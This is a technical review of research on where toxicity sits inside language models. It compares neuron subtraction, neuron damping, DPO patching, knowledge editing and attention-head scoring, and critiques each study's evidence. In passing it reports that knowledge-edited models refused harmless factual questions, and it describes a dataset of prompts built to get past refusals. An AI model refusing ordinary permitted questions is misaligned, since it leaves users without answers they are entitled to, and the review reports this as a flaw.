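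The second row shows the effect of subtracting αv at the last layer, not of switching neuron 770 off. The amount subtracted does not depend on the neuron's activation c, and little or no computation follows the subtraction. Switching the neuron off would remove its contribution cv, which varies with c, and could change what the layers above compute.

For example, if a swear word has a dot product of 2 with v and α is 3, the subtraction lowers the word's logit by 6 on every prompt (ignoring the final normalisation). Switching the neuron off would directly lower the logit by 3 if the neuron's activation is 1.5, and would do nothing if the neuron is inactive.

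The subtraction therefore acts much like a fixed penalty on a list of words, with each token w losing α(e_w · v). Any vector that promotes the same words should work about as well, even one built from the embeddings of swear words without examining any neurons. Lee and colleagues present the experiment as validating the role of these vectors in eliciting toxic outputs. It shows that the directions affect toxicity, as their top words suggest, but not that neuron 770 is necessary for the toxic text GPT-2 Medium normally writes, or even that the neuron is active when the model writes it.

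The probe vector W reduced toxicity more than the other two vectors, even though it is not a component of GPT-2 Medium. Lee and colleagues trained it separately. Since a vector that belongs to no neuron worked best, reducing toxicity with a neuron's vector is weak evidence that the neuron is the source.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect from changing the neurons' activations. Setting the 256 neurons closest to the probe to their average activations after DPO lowered GPT-2 Medium's score from 0.545 to 0.465, while subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.310. This comparison may understate the effect of changing the neurons, because DPO reduces their activations without switching them off completely, but it shows that the two interventions aren't interchangeable.

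Subtraction can also degrade newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.335, but perplexity more than doubled, from about 7 to 15. Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the increase look smaller. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from a general loss of quality.

Lee and colleagues report no control with random vectors. The obvious control would subtract randomly chosen value vectors, each scaled to raise perplexity by the same amount. If that also lowered toxicity noticeably, part of the effect in the table would come from disturbing the model. In 2022, Geva and colleagues switched on ten neurons that promote words like "safe", and their experiment offers some indirect evidence on this question.

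Switching on those ten neurons nearly halved the share of toxic continuations. Geva and colleagues also tested ten neurons chosen by using Perspective to grade the words each one promotes. These words were non-toxic but had no common theme of safety or politeness, and switching on the neurons lowered the share only from 58.5 to 52.7 per cent. Both tests set each activation to 3, so the words a neuron promotes seem to matter much more than the disturbance itself. However, perplexity rose less with the second set (to 23.8, against 25.3), so the two disturbances were not equally strong.

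### Damping neurons in seven models

AurA changes the neurons themselves, so it tests their role more directly than subtraction does. Suau and colleagues applied it to seven models, using 5,000 random prompts from the full RealToxicityPrompts collection and 25 continuations of each. The toxicity figures in the table are the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. "Zeroing" means setting only the highest-ranking neurons to zero. They chose the number of neurons for each model that reduced toxicity the most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

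| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | Toxicity, zeroing | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity, unmodified | Perplexity, AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38.2% | 34.8% | 28.9% | 29.07 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2% | 34.6% | 18.0% | 9.00 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5% | 38.9% | 24.3% | 7.39 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3% | 29.0% | 18.7% | 5.98 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2% | 34.1% | 24.0% | 5.72 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9% | 13.1% | 21.8% | 5.98 | 7.96 |
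| Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 10.3% | 17.3% | 6.24 | 6.96 |

AurA reduced toxicity in every model, by factors ranging from 1.3 in GPT-2 XL to 2.2 in Mistral-7B. Zeroing had little effect in the first five models but worked better than AurA in Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Suau and colleagues suggest the different design of Mistral-7B's MLP modules as an explanation, but did not test it.

A control on MPT-7B tested random neurons with a simpler version of the method, which multiplies the responses of all the chosen neurons by the same factor. Halving the responses of random sets of neurons left toxicity almost unchanged and made perplexity worse. With the best number of selected neurons, the simpler method cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. This control is fairer than many random-location controls, because halving a response involves no learned vector that might suit the selected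 neurons better.

The control supports the claim that the selected neurons matter more for toxic text than random ones do, which is weaker than Suau and colleagues' conclusion that these neurons generate toxicity. Toxic comments probably differ from other comments in other ways too, such as being angrier or more informal, so a neuron that responds to informal writing could also get a high AUROC. A more demanding control would damp neurons selected for how well they separate informal from formal non-toxic sentences.

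AurA harms a model more than the rise in perplexity indicates. It reduced Falcon-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 38.2 to 22.7 per cent, while raising its perplexity by only 0.52. Part of the drop came from correct answers that were too wordy for the exact-match scoring, but accuracy still fell by about 9 percentage points after allowing for these.

Human judges also noticed a loss of quality. Suau and colleagues showed them pairs of continuations, one from the original model and one from the model with AurA. On average, the judges found AurA's text less toxic in 35 per cent of cases and more toxic in 14 per cent, but they also found it less coherent in 32 per cent and more coherent in 14 per cent. For Llama 2, they found AurA's text less coherent half the time. The judges therefore saw a reduction in toxicity too, but in some models it was smaller than the classifier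 measured. For GPT-2 XL, they found AurA's text less toxic in 28 per cent of cases and more toxic in 23 per cent.

### Swear words and hostile meaning

A classifier may react to offensive words more than to hostility. Two of the examples that Lee and colleagues give show why this matters. After they subtracted the value vector of neuron 770, the model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" and "she's full of" with "it", where it had previously chosen a swear word. Both new phrases are still insults in ordinary English. (In the first case, the model went on to write about its work, so the meaning did change.)

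Results for separate kinds of toxicity help to tell the two apart. Geva and colleagues compared their method with a filter that stops GPT-2 from writing any word on a banned list. The figures are the shares of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5:

| Intervention | Profanity | Threats | Identity attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Word filter | 32.3% | 16.3% | 14.7% |
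| Ten hand-picked neurons switched on | 27.9% | 6.0% | 8.8% |

The filter removed a good deal of profanity but almost no threats, while intervening on the ten neurons reduced all three kinds of toxicity, so the intervention did more than suppress swear words. Lee and colleagues report only one overall toxicity score, so their results can't show whether subtracting a vector made GPT-2 Medium's output less hostile or only less profane.

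According to Gehman and colleagues, classifiers also overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. An intervention could therefore lower a model's toxicity score by making the model avoid mentioning minorities or using this dialect. Counting such mentions before and after the intervention would be a simple check.

The same bias can affect the choice of neurons, because Lee and colleagues and Suau and colleagues both selected them with Jigsaw's labelled comments. Jigsaw also developed the Perspective classifier, and the RoBERTa classifier was trained on Jigsaw's data. If the labels treat harmless swearing as toxic, the selection will favour neurons connected with swearing, and the classifier will then score the model's output as less toxic when those neurons are weakened. Human judges are a better check, since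 they at least don't share the classifier's training data.

The labels also limit which behaviour the selected neurons can represent. Suau and colleagues tested AurA on Falcon-7B-instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, using prompts that encourage toxic text. When they told the model not to say anything nice, AurA lowered toxicity from 68.4 to 27.2 per cent. When they asked for text that a "combative, unethical, and foolish person" might write, AurA lowered it only from 76.7 to 69.7 per cent. They suggest that Jigsaw's toxic sentences don't necessarily cover being unethical or foolish, so the neurons selected with those sentences would miss much of what the second prompt brings out.

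## How much of a model's toxicity these neurons account for

Researchers can use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to measure how much toxicity neurons contribute to the text a model normally writes. DPO makes a model much less toxic, so they can copy part of the internal change into the original model and see how much of the reduction in toxicity that part reproduces.

### What DPO does to toxic neurons

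DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 Medium wrote the preferred continuations normally, and wrote the rejected ones while their toxicity probe steered it towards toxic text. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β ln P − β ln N)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. P is the probability of the preferred continuation under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, making the preferred text twice as likely and the rejected text a tenth as likely lowers the loss to 0.55.

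DPO training lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. It reduced the activations of the toxic neurons but hardly changed the model's weights. The parameters before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99, including the 128 toxic value vectors that Lee and colleagues had selected.

In their account, the model learns to avoid the states that activate these neurons. A neuron is active when the state entering its MLP module has a positive dot product with the neuron's key vector. DPO shifts this state by a fairly consistent offset. If the dot product was 0.8 and the offset adds −1 to it, the result is −0.2 and the neuron's activation falls to almost zero, even though its key and value vectors have not changed.

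The offset comes from many small changes in earlier layers. GPT-2's non-linear function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Lee and colleagues found that most value vectors in the layers just below a toxic neuron had moved in the direction opposite to the offset, so multiplying these changes by negative activations adds to the offset. For example, a value vector that moves by −0.01 along the offset, with an activation of −0.1, contributes +0.001, and a thousand such neurons contribute 1.

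In a later version of the paper, Lee and colleagues also studied Llama 2 7B, where each neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one of which acts as a gate. DPO turns off the toxic neurons in Llama 2 through their gates. In both models, the capacity for toxic text remains after DPO, and the toxic behavior can return.

On this account, DPO changes the weights of many neurons, but toxicity falls because a few toxic neurons become less active. If that is why toxicity falls, reducing the activity of those few neurons in the original model should lower its toxicity about as much as DPO does.

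### Copying the change into the original model

Yang and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model with DPO on the pairs that Lee and colleagues made, and calculated every neuron's mean activation over 20 generated tokens for each of 1,199 prompts. They then ran each original model with chosen neurons fixed at these means.

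In GPT-2 Medium, the drop in toxicity from patching the 256 neurons closest to the probe, divided by the drop from DPO, gives the neurons' share of DPO's effect:

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 23.9%

The shares in the other models were smaller:

| Model | Original score | 256 neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
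| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.47% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

(The Mistral figure is slightly uncertain. An appendix gives the score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise the share to 18.2 per cent.)

These results are strong evidence that DPO does not work mainly by reducing the activations of the neurons closest to the probe. Still, 256 neurons are only 0.26 per cent of the total in GPT-2 Medium, so 24 per cent is a large share for such a small group. Patching 256 random neurons would show how unusual that share is.

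Patching only the neurons that promote recognisably toxic words gave shares of 19.7 per cent in GPT-2 Medium, 1.96 in Llama, 0.41 in Gemma and 0.63 in Mistral. In GPT-2 Medium, patching these 59 neurons had most of the effect of patching all 256. In Mistral, patching the 14 such neurons had almost none of the full effect, so the words a neuron promotes are a poor guide to its importance in that model.

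#### Silencing the neurons completely

DPO dampens toxic neurons without necessarily silencing them, so patching may not show everything they contribute. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, an earlier version of the same work, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) also set neurons to zero. They used the same model (GPT-2 Medium), 128 neurons and Perspective classifier as Lee and colleagues.

| Change to the original model | Toxicity | Share of DPO's effect |
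|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | |
| 128 neurons set to their means after DPO | 0.404 | 20% |
| 128 neurons set to zero | 0.409 | 18% |
| Only the 36 with positive activations set to zero | 0.398 | 22% |
| DPO | 0.208 | 100% |

Silencing 36 neurons worked slightly better than silencing all 128, probably because a toxic value vector with a negative activation makes toxic words less likely, and setting that neuron to zero removes this small effect.

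Silencing all 128 neurons, including neuron 770, also had less than a third of the effect that Lee and colleagues got by subtracting that one neuron's value vector from the last layer. The subtraction must therefore have done much more than remove the neuron's normal contribution.

Self-repair by later layers might hide part of what the silenced neurons contribute. But these neurons could explain DPO's effect only if self-repair made up for most of the loss.

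### Small changes in half of all neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each neuron writes in the direction of the probe W before and after DPO. If c and v are a neuron's activation and value vector before DPO, and c′ and v′ are those after it, the reduction in what the neuron writes is

Δ = (c v − c′ v′) · W / ‖W‖

If a value vector has a component of 0.5 along the probe's direction and its activation falls from 0.10 to 0.06, Δ is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. A neuron whose value vector points away from the probe's direction also writes towards toxicity when its activation is negative. If the component is −0.2 and the activation rises from −0.10 to −0.05, Δ is 0.01.

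According to the 2024 abstract, dampened toxic neurons account for only 4.9 per cent of the toxicity reduction. This figure is their share of the total fall in projections, and it is much lower than the roughly 20 per cent found by patching in the same paper. Projections include only what a neuron writes directly. Patching also includes how later layers respond, and its effect is measured in the text the model produces, so it gives a better estimate of the neurons' causal contribution.

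DPO lowered the projections of 58 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 52 to 53 per cent in the other models, and raised those of the rest. The net reduction comes from a fairly small imbalance between these two large groups of neurons. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper from the same project, describes DPO as a balance between these opposing effects.

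#### The four groups

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons with lower projections by the direction of their value vectors and the sign of their activations before DPO.

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | What the neuron writes | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the probe | Positive | Towards toxicity | Falls |
| Aligned with the probe | Negative | Away from toxicity | Falls further below zero |
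| Opposed to the probe | Positive | Away from toxicity | Rises |
| Opposed to the probe | Negative | Towards toxicity | Rises towards zero |

Lee and colleagues had considered only the kind of neuron in the first row. In GPT-2 Medium, that row contains 6.9 per cent of the neurons with lower projections, and the last row contains 50.9 per cent. This imbalance arises because 87 per cent of GPT-2 Medium's neurons have negative average activations. In the three newer models, about half do, and each row contains 20 to 30 per cent.

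Choosing neurons whose projections fell guarantees the pattern in the last column. The value vectors barely change, so a neuron's projection can fall only if its activation falls while its value vector is aligned with the probe, or rises while the vector is opposed to it. Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the change in a neuron's activation and its alignment with the probe, and they call the changes "largely random".

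The four groups are thus a way of sorting about half the network. A test is needed to determine whether the changes in that half reproduce the effect of DPO.

#### Patching the groups together

This table gives toxicity scores. Yang and colleagues patched the groups cumulatively, so each row adds one group to the neurons already patched.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
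|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Aligned, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Opposed, negative added | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Aligned, negative added | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Opposed, positive added | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

All four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, but achieved 94 per cent of DPO's reduction in Gemma and 85 per cent in Llama. The paper's claim that the groups match or outperform DPO across models is therefore too strong. Even in Llama, though, the four groups achieved far more than the toxic neurons, which gave only 3 per cent.

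The patch can reduce toxicity more than DPO does because it leaves out the neurons that DPO made worse. When Yang and colleagues patched those neurons instead, toxicity rose in every model, for example to 0.611 in Mistral and 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium. This is good evidence that a neuron's projection onto the probe helps predict its effect on the text. The evidence is weaker for GPT-2 Medium, where perplexity also rose from about 22 to more than 400.

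Patching all four groups also seems to have damaged GPT-2 Medium's text in a way that did not show up in perplexity. Surprisingly, perplexity stayed the same even though the patch fixed more than half of all neurons at constant values. But the overlap between the model's continuations and real Wikipedia text fell from 0.193 to 0.170, while DPO left it at 0.195. Some of the reduction in toxicity may therefore come from this damage.

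### A method that imitates DPO

Yang and colleagues also built an editing method that needs no information from a DPO-trained model. It changes the activations of a chosen fraction of neurons by a small percentage, in the direction that reduces toxicity as measured by the probe. Suppose 50,000 neurons each contribute 0.02 towards or away from toxicity. Changing each contribution by 1 per cent alters it by only 0.0002, but together the changes lower the total by 10.

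Changing 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each gave toxicity scores of 0.203 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral. This matched DPO in Llama and beat it in the other models, but overlap with Wikipedia text fell again. The researchers also replaced the probe with the difference between the average embedding of five swear words and that of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace". With the same settings, this reduced toxicity in every model, but never by as much as DPO.

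These results show that many tiny changes can be enough to make a model less toxic. They are weaker evidence that DPO works this way, because the method pushes the model away from the probe's direction at many neurons at once, and subtracting that direction in one step also reduces toxicity.

In the appendix, Yang and colleagues found that changing 50 per cent of neurons by 5 per cent each reduced toxicity less than changing 55 per cent by 1 per cent, in all four models. This is also hard to explain if the small changes simply add up, because the 5 per cent changes should then have had a much larger effect.

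### Limits of the measurements

The patches replace activations that vary from token to token with averages. A toxic neuron might have an activation of 4 just before a swear word and 0 at the other 19 tokens. If DPO halves the peak to 2, the new average is 0.1. Patching the neuron to 0.1 removes nearly the whole peak, while DPO removed only half. Averaging would therefore exaggerate the effect of dampening a neuron like this, so it cannot easily explain why the measured shares are so low.

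Averaging is a bigger concern for the four groups, since it stops half the network from responding to the text. Setting the same neurons to their averages from before DPO would show whether averaging alone reduces toxicity. Patching the other half of the network raised toxicity, which suggests that averaging does not generally make a model less toxic, but that test involved different neurons.

The shares also depend on which other neurons the experimenter patches. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-2 Medium, patching the aligned neurons with positive activations lowered toxicity by 0.118, and patching the opposed neurons with negative activations lowered it by 0.043. Patching both lowered it by 0.214, a third more than the sum of the separate effects. In Llama, patching the first group lowered toxicity by 0.008 and patching the last lowered it by 0.113, even though the groups are almost the same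 size. The last group may not be more important, because patching the other three had already changed the model.

Such an interaction could arise because the models always chose the most probable token, so a patch changes the text only if it changes which token ranks first. If a swear word leads the next most probable token by 3 logits, a patch that reduces the lead by 1 and a patch that reduces it by 2.5 each change nothing alone, but together they remove the swear word. The toxic neurons could therefore have a small share and still matter in combination. Patching the four groups without the toxic neurons would show how much of the reduction disappears.

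#### What counts as a toxic direction

The four-group analysis depends entirely on the probe, which determines the neurons that count as aligned. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 0.03 in magnitude and almost never exactly zero. Classifying every neuron as aligned or opposed therefore labels many neurons that may have nothing to do with toxicity.

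For GPT-2 Medium, Yang and colleagues also tried defining toxicity by the first three singular vectors of the 128 toxic value vectors, instead of by a single probe. Of all the model's value vectors, 74.7 per cent were aligned with at least one of the three and opposed to at least one other. These mixed alignments prevented them from forming coherent groups, so they kept using the single probe.

The figure is also almost exactly what chance would produce. Three random signs all agree a quarter of the time, so 75 per cent of random vectors would show a conflict. Most neurons seem not to point consistently towards or away from toxicity, so it is misleading to describe half the network as toxic or anti-toxic. The small changes in these neurons may still add up along the probe's direction.

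The training data also favours that direction. Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium's probe to generate the rejected continuations, so DPO learned to avoid text that the probe would classify as toxic. One would expect such training to reduce projections onto the probe. If people had written the toxic examples, DPO might have changed other directions as well. The probe also comes from the last layer, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain why the largest reductions appeared in later layers.

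### The localised and distributed accounts

In both accounts, DPO makes small changes to weights throughout the model. They differ on whether toxicity falls mainly because these changes reduce the activation of a few toxic neurons downstream. The patching results clearly favour the distributed account on this point. Andrew Lee was first author on the original paper and also co-authored the published version of the later one, which describes the earlier explanation as incomplete.

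The effect is more distributed in some models than in others. In GPT-2 Medium, about 4,000 neurons, or 4 per cent of the total, are aligned neurons with positive activations and lower projections. Patching them reproduced 41 per cent of DPO's effect. In Llama, the same group has about 61,000 neurons, and patching them reproduced only 3 per cent. The original account therefore fits the small model on which Lee and colleagues developed it better than it fits the newer ones.

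The neurons' share of DPO's effect also differs from their share of the model's toxicity. DPO lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.210, and patching cannot show which neurons produce the toxicity that remained. Setting neurons to zero is a more direct test. Doing this to the model's 128 toxic neurons lowered the original score by about 10 per cent, to 0.409.

That estimate applies to neurons chosen for their value vectors. When Suau and colleagues instead silenced the neurons that best detect toxic text, toxicity in Mistral-7B fell by nearly three-quarters. The prompts, scores and numbers of neurons differ too much for a direct comparison with the 16.5 per cent that Yang and colleagues found in Mistral. But even if the neurons closest to a probe account for little of the toxicity, other neurons in the MLP modules may account for more. Silencing the same number of neurons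 chosen by each method, with the same prompts and classifier, would show how much of the difference comes from how the neurons were chosen.

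## Locating toxicity in attention heads, layers and edited regions

The neurons closest to a toxicity probe account for only part of the toxic text a model writes, so researchers have also looked for toxicity in attention heads, whole layers and single weight matrices. Their methods differ in how they choose a part, what they do to it, and what they count as toxic.

### Toxic language and harmful compliance

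Toxic language insults, threatens or demeans people, as in "You are such a piece of trash." Harmful compliance means giving a useful answer to a request the model should refuse, such as "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?" A classifier of toxic language would probably assign a low score to a polite, accurate answer to that question.

Writing toxic language and complying with harmful requests may depend on different parts of a model, although papers often call both "toxicity". To write toxic language, a model has to give certain words high probability or express hostility. It complies with a harmful request when it fails to detect the harm, or detects it but doesn't refuse. Locating one behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the location of the other.

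### Editing the layer where two answers differ most

In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce a model's compliance with harmful requests by editing its weights. They could not apply ROME directly because it needs a subject token for its key and a target word for its new value. A harmful request may run over several sentences without a clear subject, and no single word makes a response safe.

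Their method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), uses one request with a safe and an unsafe response. It runs the model on both responses and picks the layer l where their hidden states are farthest apart:

toxic layer = the l with the largest ‖h_safe(l) − h_unsafe(l)‖

DINM then edits the second matrix of that layer's MLP module, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. ROME calculates a rank-one update from a formula, while DINM adjusts the whole matrix by a few steps of gradient descent on

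loss = −c · ln P(safe response | request) + KL divergence on an ordinary question

where c is a constant. The KL term penalises changes to the model's answer to the ordinary question. DINM also adds a sentence to the end of every user's request, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable.

A large distance between the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe response is weak evidence that a layer produces unsafe answers. The two responses differ in almost every way, since one apologises and explains while the other gives instructions. DINM's rule of choosing the layer with the largest distance also does not adjust for the size of the hidden states, which usually grows with depth as modules add to the residual stream. Suppose two states of length 10 differ by 4 in an early layer, and two states of length 100 differ by 20 in a late one. DINM would choose the late layer, although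 the relative difference there is half as large.

#### What the SafeEdit results show

To test DINM, Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit, a dataset that combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They edit a model using one request, then test it on that request, on the same question without the added prompt, and on new combinations of questions and prompts. A trained classifier judges whether each response is safe.

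On the four tests that go beyond the edited request, the average share of safe responses rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.3 to 96.8 per cent in Mistral-7B. The next table averages all five tests, including the one on the edited request.

| Version | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Added sentence, no edit | 64.8% | 71.6% |
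| Added sentence, random layer edited | 80.3% | 67.9% |
| Selected layer edited, no added sentence | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| DINM | 88.6% | 96.6% |

The added sentence alone achieved about half of DINM's improvement in both models. Editing the selected layer outperformed editing a random one by 8 points in Llama 2 and 29 in Mistral. This supports the paper's claim that the choice of layer matters, if the learning rate also suited the random layers.

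In Llama 2, the choice of layer made little difference on the request used for the edit, where DINM gave safe responses 96.0 per cent of the time and the random-layer version 96.9 per cent. On new questions with new prompts, DINM gave safe responses 77.5 per cent of the time and the random-layer version 60.1 per cent. Guo and colleagues also found, when they removed facts from models, that the location of an edit mattered mainly when the test differed from the training.

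The edited models also refused some harmless requests. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, they usually apologised and said they had no opinions. Mistral's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 51.2 to 47.5 per cent, and DINM tended to make models repeat themselves. The edit may therefore have trained the selected layer to produce refusals without removing anything that made the model comply.

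Wang and colleagues argue that DINM partly erases toxic regions, whereas DPO and ordinary fine-tuning bypass them. They found that DINM reduced the toxicity of the edited matrix, as measured by a probe, by 2.72 per cent, which is very small compared with the large fall in unsafe responses. They also found no change in the activations entering that matrix, but this was certain in advance because DINM alters nothing below it. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as hypothetical, and the evidence doesn't justify a stronger claim.

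### Patching layers, modules and neurons

Activation patching can test what a layer does before anyone edits it. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used it on six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differ in a few words, such as requests to teach children to use firearms or computers. They then copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful run and measured the effect on the next token:

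IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens, so it lies between 0 and 2. A positive effect means the patch moved the prediction towards that of the harmless run.

Suppose the model starts its answer to the harmful request with "Sorry" 80 per cent of the time, "Here" 10 per cent and other words 10 per cent. For the harmless request, the figures are 0, 80 and 20 per cent, so the distance is 1.6. If the patch changes the figures for the harmful request to 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the distance falls to 1.0 and the indirect effect is 0.6.

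Ganguli and Moraffah interpret a positive effect as evidence that a component contributes to harmful output. In this example it means the opposite, because the patch made the model less likely to refuse a harmful request. If the model complies with both requests, a positive effect may only show that the component carries information about the topic. The measure cannot distinguish these cases because it compares predictions for one token without scoring the text for harmfulness.

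In all six models, patching had positive effects in late layers, effects near zero in the middle layers and negative effects in the final layer. Late MLPs had the largest positive effects (about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example), while most attention modules had almost none. The effect was strongest for the last quarter of the prompt's tokens. This is unsurprising, as is the late site in causal tracing, because the answer has to reach the last token.

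The negative effect in the final layer is hard to reconcile with the method as the paper describes it. Replacing every hidden state in a layer with its harmless counterpart leaves nothing from the harmful prompt for later layers to use. The output should then match the harmless run exactly, giving the largest possible effect at every layer. The discrepancy might arise because the prompts differed in length or because the patch replaced only part of each state. Until someone resolves it, the layer results can't show that the paper is right to propose that the final layer acts as a gate for harmful content.

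#### No significant neurons

Ganguli and Moraffah also patched small blocks of adjacent MLP coordinates, which they call neurons. The effects were on a scale of 10⁻⁴, and in most models the late layers had no statistically significant peak. They nevertheless conclude that "a highly sparse set of neurons" mediates harmful behaviour.

The conclusion that the mechanism is sparse does not follow from the data. If 1,024 blocks contributed equally to an effect of 0.15, each would have an effect of about 0.00015, too small to stand out. A distributed mechanism would therefore produce the observed result, with clear effects for whole modules and none for individual blocks. A small group of neurons that only works in combination could also produce it. Supporting the claim of sparsity would require showing that patching the few strongest blocks together reproduces most of the module's effect.

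Steering towards "harmless" at the three layers with the largest effects also brought only a modest practical gain, improving the model's defence against harmful requests by about 4 per cent.

### Scoring heads for necessity and sufficiency

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, looked for attention heads that produce toxic language. (This is a different group from the one that developed DINM.) They rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. For a feature that is either on or off, there are three related probabilities:

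- The probability of necessity is the chance that a toxic text produced with the feature on would have been non-toxic with it off.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a non-toxic text produced with the feature off would have been toxic with it on.
- PNS is the chance, over all cases, that the text is toxic with the feature on and non-toxic with it off.

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 prompts, once with an attention head on and once with it off. For 30 prompts the text is toxic only with the head on, for 20 it is toxic both times, and for 50 it is toxic neither time. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 30/100 = 0.30. If the head is normally on for half the prompts in each group, the probability of necessity is 15/(15 + 10) = 0.6 and the probability of sufficiency is 15/(15 + 25) = 0.375.

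#### An estimate from observed activations

The paper calls an exact calculation infeasible because it needs counterfactuals, the outcomes that would have occurred with the head in the other state. Counterfactuals are a real obstacle in medicine, but a researcher can get them from a language model by running it twice and changing the head the second time. The calculation is therefore possible, although it would take a lot of compute for all 1,024 heads of Llama 3 8B, and a head's output is a vector with no natural "off" value.

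Wang and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound from activations recorded while the model reads toxic and non-toxic sentences. They fit a linear model that predicts each sentence's label from a head's output and 32 numbers that summarise all the heads. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, produces these numbers, which are meant to capture influences the heads share, such as topic and style.

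For sentence i, let s_i be the amount by which the head's output moves the predicted label away from its average, and t_i the amount by which the summary does. The head's score is

(1/2σ²) · Σ (s_i² + 2 s_i t_i)

where σ² is the variance of the prediction error. Since s² + 2st equals (s + t)² − t², the score measures how much more the predicted label varies when the model uses the head as well as the summary. As printed, it can be positive, which the logarithm of a probability cannot be, so it is better read as a way of ranking heads than as an estimate of PNS.

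This score involves no intervention on the model. The labels also describe sentences the model reads, so a head can score highly because it recognises toxic language, even if it doesn't help the model write any. The paper says it does not claim full causal identification and offers the score as a principled way to choose heads, but its abstract makes the stronger claim that the selected heads are "necessary and sufficient for toxicity".

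#### Steering and removing the selected heads

Wang and colleagues use inference-time intervention to reduce toxicity. Wang and Veitch examined the same steering method for truthfulness. Here, the steering vector for each attention head points from toxic to non-toxic activations. A "local" version calculates the vector mainly from the 256 example pairs most similar to the current prompt.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on prompts derived from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups. Toxicity is the average score from Detoxify.

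| Change to the model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2499 | 13.01 |
| Heads with the most accurate probes steered | 0.2081 | 19.42 |
| 36 highest-scoring heads steered | 0.1829 | 13.02 |
| The same 36 heads, local version | 0.1728 | 14.76 |
| 36 random heads, local version | 0.2446 | 14.85 |
| 36 highest-scoring heads removed | 0.2088 | 16.09 |
| 36 heads with the most accurate probes removed | 0.2392 | 30.53 |

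Steering the selected heads lowered toxicity by 27 per cent, and the local version lowered it by 31 per cent. The local version's advantage depends on its settings. With the same heads and steering strength, its four other published combinations of settings gave scores between 0.2107 and 0.2359, all worse than the simpler method.

The random-head result has the weakness that Wang and Veitch identified, since the steering vectors may not suit random heads. The removal experiment is more informative because it uses no steering vector. Removing the 36 heads lowered toxicity by 16.4 per cent, much more than removing the heads with the most accurate probes did. This is good evidence that the PNS score identifies heads with some influence on toxic output.

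It is also evidence against the paper's stronger claim. About 84 per cent of the original toxicity remained without these heads, so they are not necessary for most of it, although self-repair by other heads may hide part of their contribution. Perplexity rose by nearly a quarter, although the paper describes it as staying near the baseline. No experiment tested sufficiency by activating the heads in a non-toxic run and checking whether toxic text appeared. Steering also lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 51.4 to 46.7 per cent, so the heads are not dedicated to toxicity.

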